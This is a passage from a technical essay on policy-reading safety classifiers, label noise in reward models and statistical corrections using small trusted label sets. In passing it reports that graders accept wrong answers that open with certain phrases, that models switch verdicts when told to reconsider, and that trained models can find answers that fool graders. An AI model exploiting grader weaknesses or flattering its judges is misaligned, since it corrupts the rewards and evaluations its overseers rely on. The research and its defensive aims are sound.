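| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 53.4 | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

Random guessing would get both halves of a pair right 25% of the time. The specialised safety classifiers in the first three rows scored far lower, so they must usually have given the same verdict whichever rules they received. One of them, SafeGuard-VL, comes from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), a project meant to help classifiers handle changing written policies.

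A low score doesn't prove that a classifier ignored the rules, because one that fails to detect a weapon will also give the same verdict whatever the rules are. Song and colleagues found that models struggled more with risks that depend on fine visual detail, such as private information, which suggests that errors in perception explain part of the problem.

PolicyShiftGuard, the team's own classifier, started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained on matched pairs of this kind. An extra hinge loss requires its score s for "unsafe" to be higher under the blocking rules than under the permissive ones by at least m:

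max(0, m − [s(blocking rules) − s(permissive rules)])

Without this term, F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, even though the training examples were the same. The method was 86.3% accurate on the kinds of written policies used in training but only 69.9% accurate on new ones, where Gemini reached 78.3%.

Tests on text show similar problems. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" in just 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 64% of cases without reasoning and 82% with reasoning, although without reasoning it had recognised few of the original violations. Shuffling the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy on another test from 81.7% to 74.2%. One likely reason is that DynaGuard's training conversations were written to fit particular rules, so the model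 could learn what a violation usually looks like without checking whether the rule was present.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) criticises DynaBench for including rules such as "Never use emojis", which test general instruction following more than safety. Its own benchmark requires models to list exactly which rules in a written policy have been broken, and the policies average about 20 rules. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, succeeded in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some had exceptions or conditions, and 12.9% when the rules used invented concepts. These scores are lower than accuracy on individual rules would be, because one wrong verdict fails the whole case. If errors on separate rules were independent, 97% accuracy per rule would produce a perfect list of 20 verdicts about 54% of the time, and 90% accuracy about 12% of the time. Exceptions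 still clearly make the task harder, and even the short self-harm page has one, since rule 3 overrides rule 1.

### Cost, delay and revision

Reading the rules takes computing power every time. A 500-token page attached to a 100-token message makes the input six times as long, although a developer can save some of the work by storing the computation for the page and reusing it. Reasoning in words costs much more. Li and colleagues measured the following on one GPU, averaged over two tests:

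| Classifier | Reasoning before the verdict | Time per case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-4B | None | 0.23 seconds | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.24 seconds | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | In words | 8.4 seconds | 71.1% |
| LPG-4B | Compressed | 0.75 seconds | 84.5% |

LPG, the team's own classifier, replaces most of the written reasoning with ten steps in which the model feeds its internal activations back into itself without producing words. Most of its lead comes from a test that resembled its training data, where it scored 96.9%. On the other test, these steps added about 4 points compared with the same model without them.

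Reasoning doesn't always help. When Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard to give only a verdict, it had an F1 of 76.9, compared with 64.6 for a version trained to reason first. The verdict-only version answered in 0.16 seconds. By contrast, OpenAI has used up to 16% of total computing power on safety reasoning in some recent launches.

The main advantage of policy-reading classifiers is that they are easy to revise. OpenAI often launches a product with strict written policies and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks. Editing a policy takes less time than retraining a classifier, since even Sangfor's largely automated retraining takes most of a day. A developer still has to check each edit on cases that have already been judged, because the classifier may not apply the new wording and the rules may still be ambiguous.

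Judged examples are harder to add than rules because they take up more space. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), ten examples for each of ten labels were too many for open models to read at once, so the researchers split every decision into three. The system in *Case as Judge* (2026) instead keeps judged cases in a separate library, looks up similar ones, and combines their labels in a vote. A developer can change the standard by editing the library, but the system that compares cases first had to be trained on 100,000 annotated posts.

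### Labelling data for a smaller classifier

A developer can get much of the flexibility at a lower running cost by using the policy-reading model to label data for a smaller classifier:

1. The large model applies the written policy to a collection of real or synthetic texts.
2. People check some of its labels, especially near the boundary.
3. The developer trains a small classifier on the labels, without the written policy as an input.
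4. When a rule changes, the large model relabels the same texts and the developer retrains the small classifier.

Eight seconds per text is too slow for live chat but acceptable for labelling, since one GPU could label ten thousand texts in about a day. The large model can also enforce a new rule directly until the small classifier is ready. DynaGuard was trained using a version of this method, in which GPT-4o labelled the data, but the resulting classifier still reads the rules.

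The two models can also work together after launch, much like the two stages of Constitutional Classifiers++. For self-harm and biology, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first, and Safety Reasoner reviews what they flag. If the large model uses 100 times as much compute per message as the small one and reviews 2% of messages, the combined system uses only 3 times as much compute as the small classifier alone. SingGuard does something similar within one model, which gives a quick verdict and reasons further only when it is unsure.

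Neither arrangement removes the large model's mistakes. In the combined system, the large model also never receives the messages that the small classifier misses. If the large model treats every mention of a dose as a method, a small classifier trained on its labels will also block the nurse's message, and labelling more texts the same way will only make the small classifier more confident in that error.

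## Random and systematic errors in the labels

More labels help with random errors, which are wrong labels whose direction does not depend on the features of the response, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button. Systematic errors consistently favour responses with some feature, such as length or the absence of a dose. The two kinds of error can affect a reward model very differently even when they make the same share of labels wrong.

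### Random flips

Suppose a careful labeller would prefer reply a to reply b with probability p, and something then flips the label at random with probability e. The recorded label favours a if the labeller preferred a and no flip occurred, or if the labeller preferred b and a flip did:

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

Suppose a is preferred to b with probability p, and each label is flipped at random with probability e. The recorded labels then favour a with probability p′, where p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). As long as e is below one half, the flips move preferences closer to an even split but don't reverse them. For example, if p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, p′ is 0.74, so a reward model fitted to enough of these labels will still rank a above b.

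The gap between the two scores does shrink. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap is log(p / (1 − p)), and strong preferences lose the most:

| True preference | After 20% flips | Gap before | Gap after | Share of gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

Smaller gaps between reward scores matter in reinforcement learning because the reward is weighed against other terms, such as the KL penalty. A reply that describes a suicide method should score far below a safe reply, but randomly flipped labels remove most of that difference.

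Extra labels can make up for the certainty lost to randomly flipped labels. If two replies are closely matched and a fraction e of the labels are flipped, a developer needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels to be as sure which reply is better as they would be without the flips. At a flip rate of 20%, that is 2.8 times as many.

### A labeller who likes length

Now suppose that the labeller makes no random errors but adds 1 to the log-odds of the longer reply. If the longer reply should win with probability 0.40, its true log-odds are −0.41. The labeller's bias raises them to 0.59, a probability of 0.64, which reverses the order of the two replies.

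The table compares this labeller with one who has no bias but flips 20% of labels at random. It shows how often a majority of the labels picks the better, shorter reply.

| Labels for this pair | Random flips | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 36% |
| 11 | 66% | 16% |
| 101 | 89% | Less than 1% |

A reward model can fit biased labels perfectly. If a labeller gives responses a bonus of b for each word, the best-fitting scores are r(y) + b × length(y), where r is the true reward and y is the response. These scores will predict the same labeller's choices on new pairs as well as any scores can, so a test on held-out labels won't reveal the bias.

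### Experiments with corrupted labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped a share of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) as reward models on the altered data. The average score gap between preferred and rejected test replies halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma.

The flip formula implies that the best-fitting gaps halve at a flip rate of 25% or lower, so Gemma held up better than the formula predicts. One possible reason is that the models trained for only one pass over the data, which may have left their scores short of the best fit even with clean labels. Gemma's figure is also an interpolation, since Wu tested no rate between 30% and 50%.

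Accuracy barely changed, because it depends only on which reply scores higher. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points at a swap rate of 10% and by 4.5 points at 30%. A developer who monitors accuracy alone could easily miss the damage. Wu gives an example from UltraFeedback, where correcting a scoring bug changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples. The bug was found only by manual inspection, months after the release.

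Random errors in the labels also led to a systematic error in the scores. The correlation between a reply's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Random swaps contain no information about length, so they can't have taught the model to score longer replies higher. Length is probably easier to learn than subtler features, so the model still learns it when noise hides them. The model ranked replies partly by length even with half the labels swapped, which leaves nothing to learn.

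Which labels are wrong seems to matter too. When Wu swapped only the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, both models lost nearly all of their signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu attributes this to close pairs providing most of the learning signal. That explanation seems incomplete, because a swapped pair with a large gap produces a large loss and should push the model hard in the wrong direction. If the result holds up, it is bad news, because labellers probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

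Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, studied labels that also record how much better one reply is, on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. Their reward model learns a set of thresholds along with its scores. The thresholds divide the possible score gaps into seven ranges, one for each point on the scale. The researchers corrupted the training labels in two ways and measured average accuracy on RewardBench:

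| Share of labels corrupted | Moved one step up or down | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

The one-step moves are random errors, because each label was equally likely to move up or down. They also never reverse a preference, since one step can at most turn "slightly better" into a tie. The paper calls the moves "systematic shift noise" and concludes that the thresholds absorb systematic biases, but neither test included an error that consistently favoured one kind of reply.

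Random replacement also reverses fewer labels than it replaces. A random label reverses the original three times in seven, so replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of them. Afsharrad and colleagues describe the result at 25% replacement as matching the clean baseline, although it is 3.9 points lower. The one-step results vary by almost as much without any clear pattern, so some of that drop could be due to chance.

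### Biases of graders and reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured five systematic errors: preferences for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions so that they contained more of it, then rewrite the results to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both answers. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as graders.

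The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. The graders (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

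A strong preference for a feature isn't always an error. The reward models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually chose it too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. A list may still not suit a particular specification. For example, a message to someone who wants to die would probably read badly as bullet points.

The biases may come partly from the preference pairs on which all four reward models were trained. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, the answer with a list was preferred in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon was preferred in 54.4% of the pairs where only one had jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that reward models exaggerate such patterns. But the preference for jargon in these pairs is so slight that the language models underlying the reward models may also have contributed to that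 bias.

To counteract the biases, the team selected pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose by about 4 points for flattery and 5 for lists, where the reward models had not favoured the feature more than people did. The method doesn't require an estimate of how often the labels are wrong, but the developer has to know which features to target and whether the model overvalues them.

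Position bias is easier to handle. Suppose a grader adds 1 to the log-odds of the first reply. If a reply should win with probability 0.40, the grader gives it 0.64 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes second. Shuffling the order makes the average 0.42, so the bias behaves like a random error and the better reply is still preferred on average. Averaging the log-odds over both orders removes this bias completely. Shuffling doesn't correct a length bias, because the longer reply is longer in either position. It also doesn't stop graders from favouring text that they or closely related models wrote, though using a grader from a different model family can help.

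Some graders also respond to particular phrases. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which graders including GPT-4o accepted 35 to 67% of wrong answers that began with a statement that the problem would be solved step by step.

Suggestions from the developer can have a similar effect. Wu had 13 language models choose between two replies, then told them the other reply was much better and they should reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time. A grading prompt that hints at the expected answer could therefore bias every label in the same direction.

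Some labeling errors are hard to catch by asking people to explain their choices. Wu had 50 participants choose between two replies and then, in 200 cases, showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap in 9% of these cases. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply, which claims that Lucifer is a planet, the participant defended it as "specific and accurate". Annotation tools that keep both replies on screen would probably make such swaps easier to notice.

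Working conditions might also cause systematic errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress changes what raters prefer. If stress affects different raters in different ways, the errors will tend to average out over many labels. But if weeks of reading distressing messages make most raters favour, for example, instant reassurance over careful advice, averaging won't remove the bias, even when the raters work independently. The paper offers no data, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from ranking replies. Developers collecting labels on self-harm conversations still have good reason to check for this bias.

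### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the developer knows the flip rate, the training loss can allow for it. Let L(a) be the ordinary loss when the label favours a, which is −log sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), and L(b) the loss when it favours b. For a label that favours a, the corrected loss is

[(1 − e) × L(a) − e × L(b)] / (1 − 2e)

Cai and colleagues trace corrections of this kind to work on noisy labels by Natarajan and colleagues in 2013. Suppose a really is better than b, the reward model scores it 1 point higher, and e, the share of labels that are flipped, is 0.2. Then L(a) is 0.31 and L(b) is 1.31. The corrected loss is −0.02 for a correct label and 1.65 for a flipped one. Averaged over all the labels, it is 0.31, the same as the loss with clean labels.

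Another version builds the flips into the prediction:

−log( e + (1 − 2e) × sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) )

A reward model trained with this loss will learn a gap of 2.20 instead of 1.05 when 74% of the labels favour a, because the loss treats some of the disagreement as flipped labels.

Both versions undo the pull towards 0.5 by moving each preference further from 0.5 on whichever side it already lies. This does harm when a systematic error has reversed the order. Suppose that the better reply deserves to win 60% of the time in every pair and is the longer one in half of them. The labeller who likes length picks the better reply in 80% of cases when it is longer and 36% when it is shorter, or 58% overall. Random flips at a rate of about 10% would also give 58%. If the developer corrects for a 10% flip rate, the labeller's preference for a longer, worse reply rises from 0.64 to 0.68, further from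 the correct value of 0.40.

The correction fails because it assumes a single flip rate for every pair, whatever the replies look like. To check this assumption, the developer needs labels without the same bias, such as a small trusted set.

### Noisy yes-or-no rewards

Many rewards are a plain yes or no, such as whether a program passes its tests. Let FP be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and FN the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP, so the expected gap between them is

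(1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FP − FN

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the gap is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. If both rates equal e, the gap is 1 − 2e, the same factor as for flipped preferences.

Cai and colleagues correct the reward by subtracting FP and then dividing by 1 − FP − FN. In this example a "yes" becomes 1.29 and a "no" becomes −0.14, which average out to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Their second correction needs only FN. It multiplies the training update by FN for an accepted answer and by FN − 1 for a rejected one, here 0.2 and −0.8. The multiplier averages 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so the model learns by making wrong answers less likely.

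To estimate FN during training, another grader rechecks a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 400. If the other grader rechecks 40 of the rejected answers and finds 15 correct, about 150 of the 400 were probably correct. FN is then 150 / 750, or 20%, provided the checker never accepts a wrong answer and the other grader makes no mistakes.

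The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests after training with different rewards:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.2 | 12.6 |
| Rule-based checker | 41.1 | 15.9 |
| Language model as judge | 29.6 | 8.7 |
| Checker, with rejections open to appeal | 39.3 | 14.1 |
| Checker, with FN correction | 43.1 | 17.3 |

The correction did best for both models, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from correcting errors. If the error rates are constant, as the method assumes, the uncorrected reward already pushes training in the right direction on average, only less strongly. GRPO, a common algorithm, also standardises the rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt, which cancels any correction that only shifts and rescales them. Cai and colleagues point this out and skip the standardisation in their corrected runs,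 so some of the improvement may come from skipping it.

Another test used errors that depended on the format of the answer. The false-positive rate was 20% for every format, but the false-negative rate was 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Without a correction, a smaller Qwen model's score fell from 20.3 before training to 17.6. With the false-negative correction, it reached 31.9. A correction based on one rate can therefore help even when errors depend on a feature. In this test, however, right answers in every format were still more likely to be accepted than wrong ones, at least 55% compared with 20%. If a grader accepts 67% of wrong answers that open with a favoured phrase and 55% of right answers without it, the wrong answers will receive more reward on average, and neither rescaling the rewards nor shifting them by a constant can change that.

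### When learning reverses

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether grading errors merely slow learning or can reverse it. They use the same factor, J = 1 − FP − FN, and describe how GRPO changes p, the probability that the trained model answers a given prompt wrongly. In the simplest case,

dp/dt = −η × J × p²(1 − p)² / σ(p)

Here η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every quantity on the right except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, the model eventually stops giving wrong answers. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving. If J is negative, which happens when the two error rates add up to more than 1, the model eventually gives only wrong answers. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python code with deliberately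 corrupted rewards, and its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

When J is positive, the theory predicts that a noisy grader eventually produces the same accuracy as a perfect one. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long when J is 0.5. Judging by their equations, this seems too low for the later stages. If both error rates are 0.25, the late-stage formulas give about four times as many steps as with a perfect grader to bring wrong answers down to 1%, and about 14 times as many to reach 0.1%. By then, nearly every answer the grader rejects is right. The theory also assumes that the model sometimes produces a right answer at the start of training and that the grader treats all wrong answers alike. In practice, error rates can rise as the trained model finds answers that fool the grader.

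J can also differ from one kind of prompt to another, so it can be negative for one kind even when the average is high. Suppose the grader that mistakes every dose for a method rejects 90% of accurate answers to the nurse and accepts 90% of needless refusals. J is then −0.8 for her question, and training on the grader's labels would teach the model to refuse her, even if the grader were nearly perfect on everything else.

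## Measuring and correcting labels with a small trusted set

A developer needs a trusted set to find systematic errors, such as a grader labeling every mention of a dose as a suicide method. With a few hundred careful labels, a developer can choose between graders, estimate how often a grader is wrong, and correct a much larger set of machine labels, though a few hundred are too few to train most reward models or safety classifiers.

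### Choosing a prompt and a threshold

Suppose the developer has 300 trusted labels and two prompts for the grader. Testing both prompts on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because only the cases where their verdicts differ affect the result. If only the first prompt is right on 18 cases and only the second is right on 6, the first is 4 percentage points more accurate, give or take 3.2 points at 95% confidence. If the developer had tested each prompt on a different 300 cases, and both were about 90% accurate, the margin of error would be 4.8 points, too wide for a 4-point difference to show which prompt was better.

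Trying many prompts makes the best-scoring one look more accurate than it is. If ten prompts are all 90% accurate and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 93% on 200 cases by luck. The developer should measure the chosen prompt again on new cases. OpenAI did not do this with its 518 labelled replies for Rule-Based Rewards.

Setting a threshold takes even more data. Suppose a developer runs a classifier on 300 harmless requests and sets the threshold so that three of them, or 1%, are flagged. The threshold then depends on the few highest scores in the sample, and the false-alarm rate on new requests could easily be from 0.4% to 3%.

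### How many errors a perfect score allows

A grader with error rate e labels n random cases without a mistake with probability (1 − e)^n. Suppose it gets all 118 trusted cases right. A grader that is wrong 2.5% of the time would still do this 5% of the time, since 0.975^118 is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the developer can therefore rule out only error rates above about 2.5%. On 100,000 items, that could still mean 2,500 wrong labels. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases:

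| Cases checked, with no errors | Highest error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 118 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A small trusted set provides much less evidence about a particular kind of case than about overall accuracy. If 9% of items break the written policy, a random sample of 500 will contain about 45 violations. A grader that misses five of them has an estimated miss rate of 11%, but the true rate could be from about 4% to 24%. If the 45 violations are divided evenly among three rules, each rule has only 15, and a grader that catches all 15 for one rule could still have a true miss rate as high as 18% on that rule.

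### Combining trusted and machine labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a small trusted set with many machine labels without assuming that the machine labels are accurate. For an average, their method is the same as an older one from survey statistics. Let Y be the trusted label, with 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and let f be the machine label for the same item. The true violation rate is the average of Y, which we can split in two:

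average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f)

The machine can label everything, so the developer estimates the first part from the large set. The second part is the machine's bias, which the developer estimates from the trusted set. The 95% margin is

1.96 × sqrt( Var(Y − f) / n + Var(f) / N )

where n is the number of trusted labels and N is the size of the large set.

Suppose a classifier flags 12% of 100,000 items and experts check a random 500. They find 20 false flags (4%) and 5 missed violations (1%). The average of Y − f, the expert label minus the classifier's label, is 1% − 4% = −3%, so the estimated violation rate is 12% − 3% = 9%. The variance of Y − f is 0.05 − 0.03², or 0.049, which gives a margin of error of 1.95 points. The 500 expert labels alone would give a margin of 2.5 points, and about 825 would be needed to match the combined estimate's margin.

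The gain comes from removing some of the luck in the sample. Suppose the 500 happened to include 70 flagged items instead of the expected 60, with the same numbers of false flags and misses. The violation rate estimated from the trusted labels alone would be 11%, but the combined estimate would still be 12% + (11% − 14%) = 9%.

With a poor classifier, the correction can add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the machine labels a weight, λ:

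estimate = average of Y on the trusted set + λ × (average of f on the large set − average of f on the trusted set)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the machine labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value depends on how closely the two kinds of label agree. It is about 0.65 for the classifier above and 0.28 for a worse one with 8% false flags and 5% misses. These are the margins with 500 trusted labels:

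| Classifier's errors | Trusted labels alone | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% false flags, 1% misses | 2.5 points | 1.95 points | 1.7 points |
| 8% false flags, 5% misses | 2.5 points | 3.2 points | 2.4 points |

In practice, the developer has to estimate λ from the same few trusted labels. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that estimating λ this way can give a worse result than using the trusted labels alone when the trusted set is small and the machine labels are only weakly related to the truth. The paper also cites a limit for evaluating new models. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can more than halve the number of trusted labels needed.

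### Correcting a training loss

The same idea works for training, because a training loss is also an average. The corrected loss is

average loss with machine labels, over the large set + average of (loss with trusted label − loss with machine label), over the trusted set

The labeller that favours length picks a longer, worse reply 64% of the time, when that reply should win 40% of the time. On such pairs, the trusted labels average 0.24 lower than the machine labels, so the corrected loss is lowest at a probability of 0.64 − 0.24 = 0.40. Correcting for a single flip rate moved the probability the wrong way, to 0.68. The trusted set must contain enough of these pairs, but nobody has to know in advance that length is the problem.

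Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, show that this correction is equivalent to exaggerating the labels on trusted pairs. The new label is

machine label + (total pairs / trusted pairs) × (trusted label − machine label)

Suppose a quarter of the pairs are trusted. If the machine labels the first reply as better (1) and a person labels the second as better (0), the new label is 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3. The extra weight makes up for similar pairs that nobody checked, where the machine probably made the same mistake. But the loss on a single pair with a label of −3 has no lower limit, so a model that memorises the trusted pairs could keep reducing its loss without learning anything about the others.

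*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO needs no separate reward model because it uses β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) as the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, so each preference pair changes the trained model directly. The paper also reweights the trusted pairs if their replies came from a different model than the replies in the large set.

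The theory assumes that the trained model can represent the reward behind people's choices, and that every relevant reply has a non-negligible chance of appearing. The part of the error bound that depends on the trusted set grows with sqrt(ν / n), where n is the number of trusted labels and ν is the share of pairs on which machine and human labels differ. A grader whose labels differ from people's on 10% of pairs therefore needs about a quarter as many trusted labels to make this part equally small as one whose labels differ on 40%.

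In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random and restored the correct labels on 20% of the pairs. The table shows win rates judged by automatic evaluators. These rates are comparable only within a row. In the last row, a small language model supplied the machine labels and a larger one took the place of human labelers.

| Task | Trained on all labels, uncorrected | Corrected | Trained on correct labels only |
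|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model's labels | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The gains are large, but 20% is a lot of trusted labels, about 5,000 for the film reviews if each of the 25,000 training texts supplied one pair. The first three rows test random errors, which a simple flip-rate correction is designed to handle, and the team did not compare the two methods. The last row is a better test of systematic errors, although the model that stood in for people also judged the results.

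### Removing only part of the bias

Adding more machine labels eventually stops helping, because the correction is only as precise as the trusted set. Frankel and colleagues therefore accept some bias in return for less noise. Their method, ABC-Align, removes only a share a of the estimated bias. When there are plenty of machine labels, the best share is

a = B² / (B² + V)

where B is the size of the bias in the training update and V is the variance that remains after the best unbiased correction. Suppose V is 0.01. If B is 0.05, the best share is 0.2, and the expected squared error is 0.002 instead of 0.01. If B is 0.3, the best share rises to 0.9, and the error is 0.009, barely better than full correction. Nobody knows B beforehand, so the program adjusts the share during training by comparing human and machine labels on the trusted pairs.

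The team trained the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter reward model, using human labels for 5% of an 80,000-pair dataset, or about 3,900 pairs. Smaller reward models labelled the rest. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs. The "full correction" column shows results for an earlier method that always removes all the estimated bias.

| Machine labels' agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels, uncorrected | Full correction | ABC-Align |
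|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (random scorer) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best in every row, but two of the results are odd. The random scorer's labels contain no information about what people prefer, yet adding them raised accuracy by 5 points. ABC-Align also did better with labels that were 74% accurate than with ones that were 82% accurate. Some of the gain must come from something other than the information in the labels, perhaps steadier training or chance, and the table gives no margins of error.

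Frankel and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model with DPO on about 60,000 pairs. They used correct labels for 5% of the pairs and flipped 10% of the rest at random. The model was 72% accurate on held-out preferences, compared with 69% with full correction, 67% without correction and 64% when trained on that 5% alone.

Of the three studies, only Pham and colleagues compared their method with losses designed for noisy labels. They trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, on 1,250 pairs labelled by people and 3,750 labelled by a vision model that agreed with people about 80% of the time. The scores come from PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer:

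| Training method | Vision model's labels | 20% of labels flipped at random |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected DPO | 21.71 | 21.49 |
| Label smoothing (moves labels towards 0.5) | 21.64 | 21.62 |
| Training for the worst plausible errors | 21.63 | 21.66 |
| Corrected with trusted labels | 21.91 | 21.72 |

Training on the 1,250 human labels alone scored 21.76, and training on human labels for all 5,000 pairs scored 21.88. With the vision model's labels, the corrected method did about as well as training on all 5,000 human labels. With random flips, it did slightly worse than training on the 1,250 human labels alone. The comparison does not include the loss that corrects for a known flip rate.

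Labels from CLIP, an older model that agreed with people only half the time, worked nearly as well as the vision model's labels (21.90), which is harder to explain. With SDXL, a larger image generator, adding CLIP's labels to the human labels made no difference (22.57 either way), but adding the vision model's labels raised the score to 22.83, as the theory predicts.

### When the correction fails

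The basic method assumes that the trusted cases come from the same population as the large set, as they do when drawn at random from real traffic. Hard cases chosen by experts violate this assumption. They are useful for comparing prompts, but they will make the grader look worse than it is on ordinary traffic.

Even a random set goes out of date. Suppose that violations double from 9% to 18% of items, while the classifier still catches 89% of violations and flags 4.4% of allowed items. It now flags 19.6% of items, and the old correction of −3 points gives 16.6%, which is too low. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two rates into its estimates. The simplest calculation of this kind gives the right answer here:

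(0.196 − 0.044) / (0.889 − 0.044) = 0.18

This calculation also fails if the violations change, for example because users adopt slang that the classifier doesn't recognise. The method can use separate rates for different groups of cases, but the trusted set must then cover each group. Reweighting also can't make up for a kind of conversation that the trusted set lacks, such as the one with the woman writing her will.

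The correction also assumes the trusted labels are correct. Suppose two experts agree on 75% of yes-or-no verdicts, similar to the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI. If their errors are independent and equally frequent, each expert is wrong about 15% of the time, so a perfect grader checked against one of them would appear to have a 15% error rate. Using the majority verdict of three experts reduces this to about 6%. But if the experts disagree because they interpret a rule differently, adding votes only shows which interpretation is more popular, and the developer has to decide what the rule should mean.

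Rare harms barely affect an average. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a particular harm, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. In that case, a grader could miss every such conversation without changing the estimate.

The machine labeller must not have learned from the trusted labels used to correct it. A grader fine-tuned on those labels may reproduce them perfectly, so its measured bias would be zero even though it still makes errors on new cases. Pham and colleagues point out that splitting the set avoids this problem but leaves fewer labels for each purpose. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) makes better use of the labels by rotating the split, so that each one helps to train some predictors and to check another that has not seen it. The same problem arises when a developer uses the trusted set to choose a prompt. In the earlier example, setting aside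 150 of the 500 labels to choose the prompt would widen the margin of error from 1.95 to 2.3 points.

### Which cases to label next

A developer can often learn more by checking the cases the machine is most likely to get wrong. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give uncertain cases a higher chance of selection and then divide each correction by that chance, which keeps the estimate unbiased. On data from opinion research, the census and protein science, the method matched the accuracy of random sampling with far fewer labels.

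In the earlier example, a third of the 12,000 flagged items are false flags, but only about 1% of the 88,000 unflagged items are missed violations. A random sample of 500 would include about 60 flagged items. If the experts instead check 190 flagged and 310 unflagged items, the margin falls to 1.3 points. Each flagged item they check then represents 63 flagged items, and each unflagged one represents 284 unflagged items.

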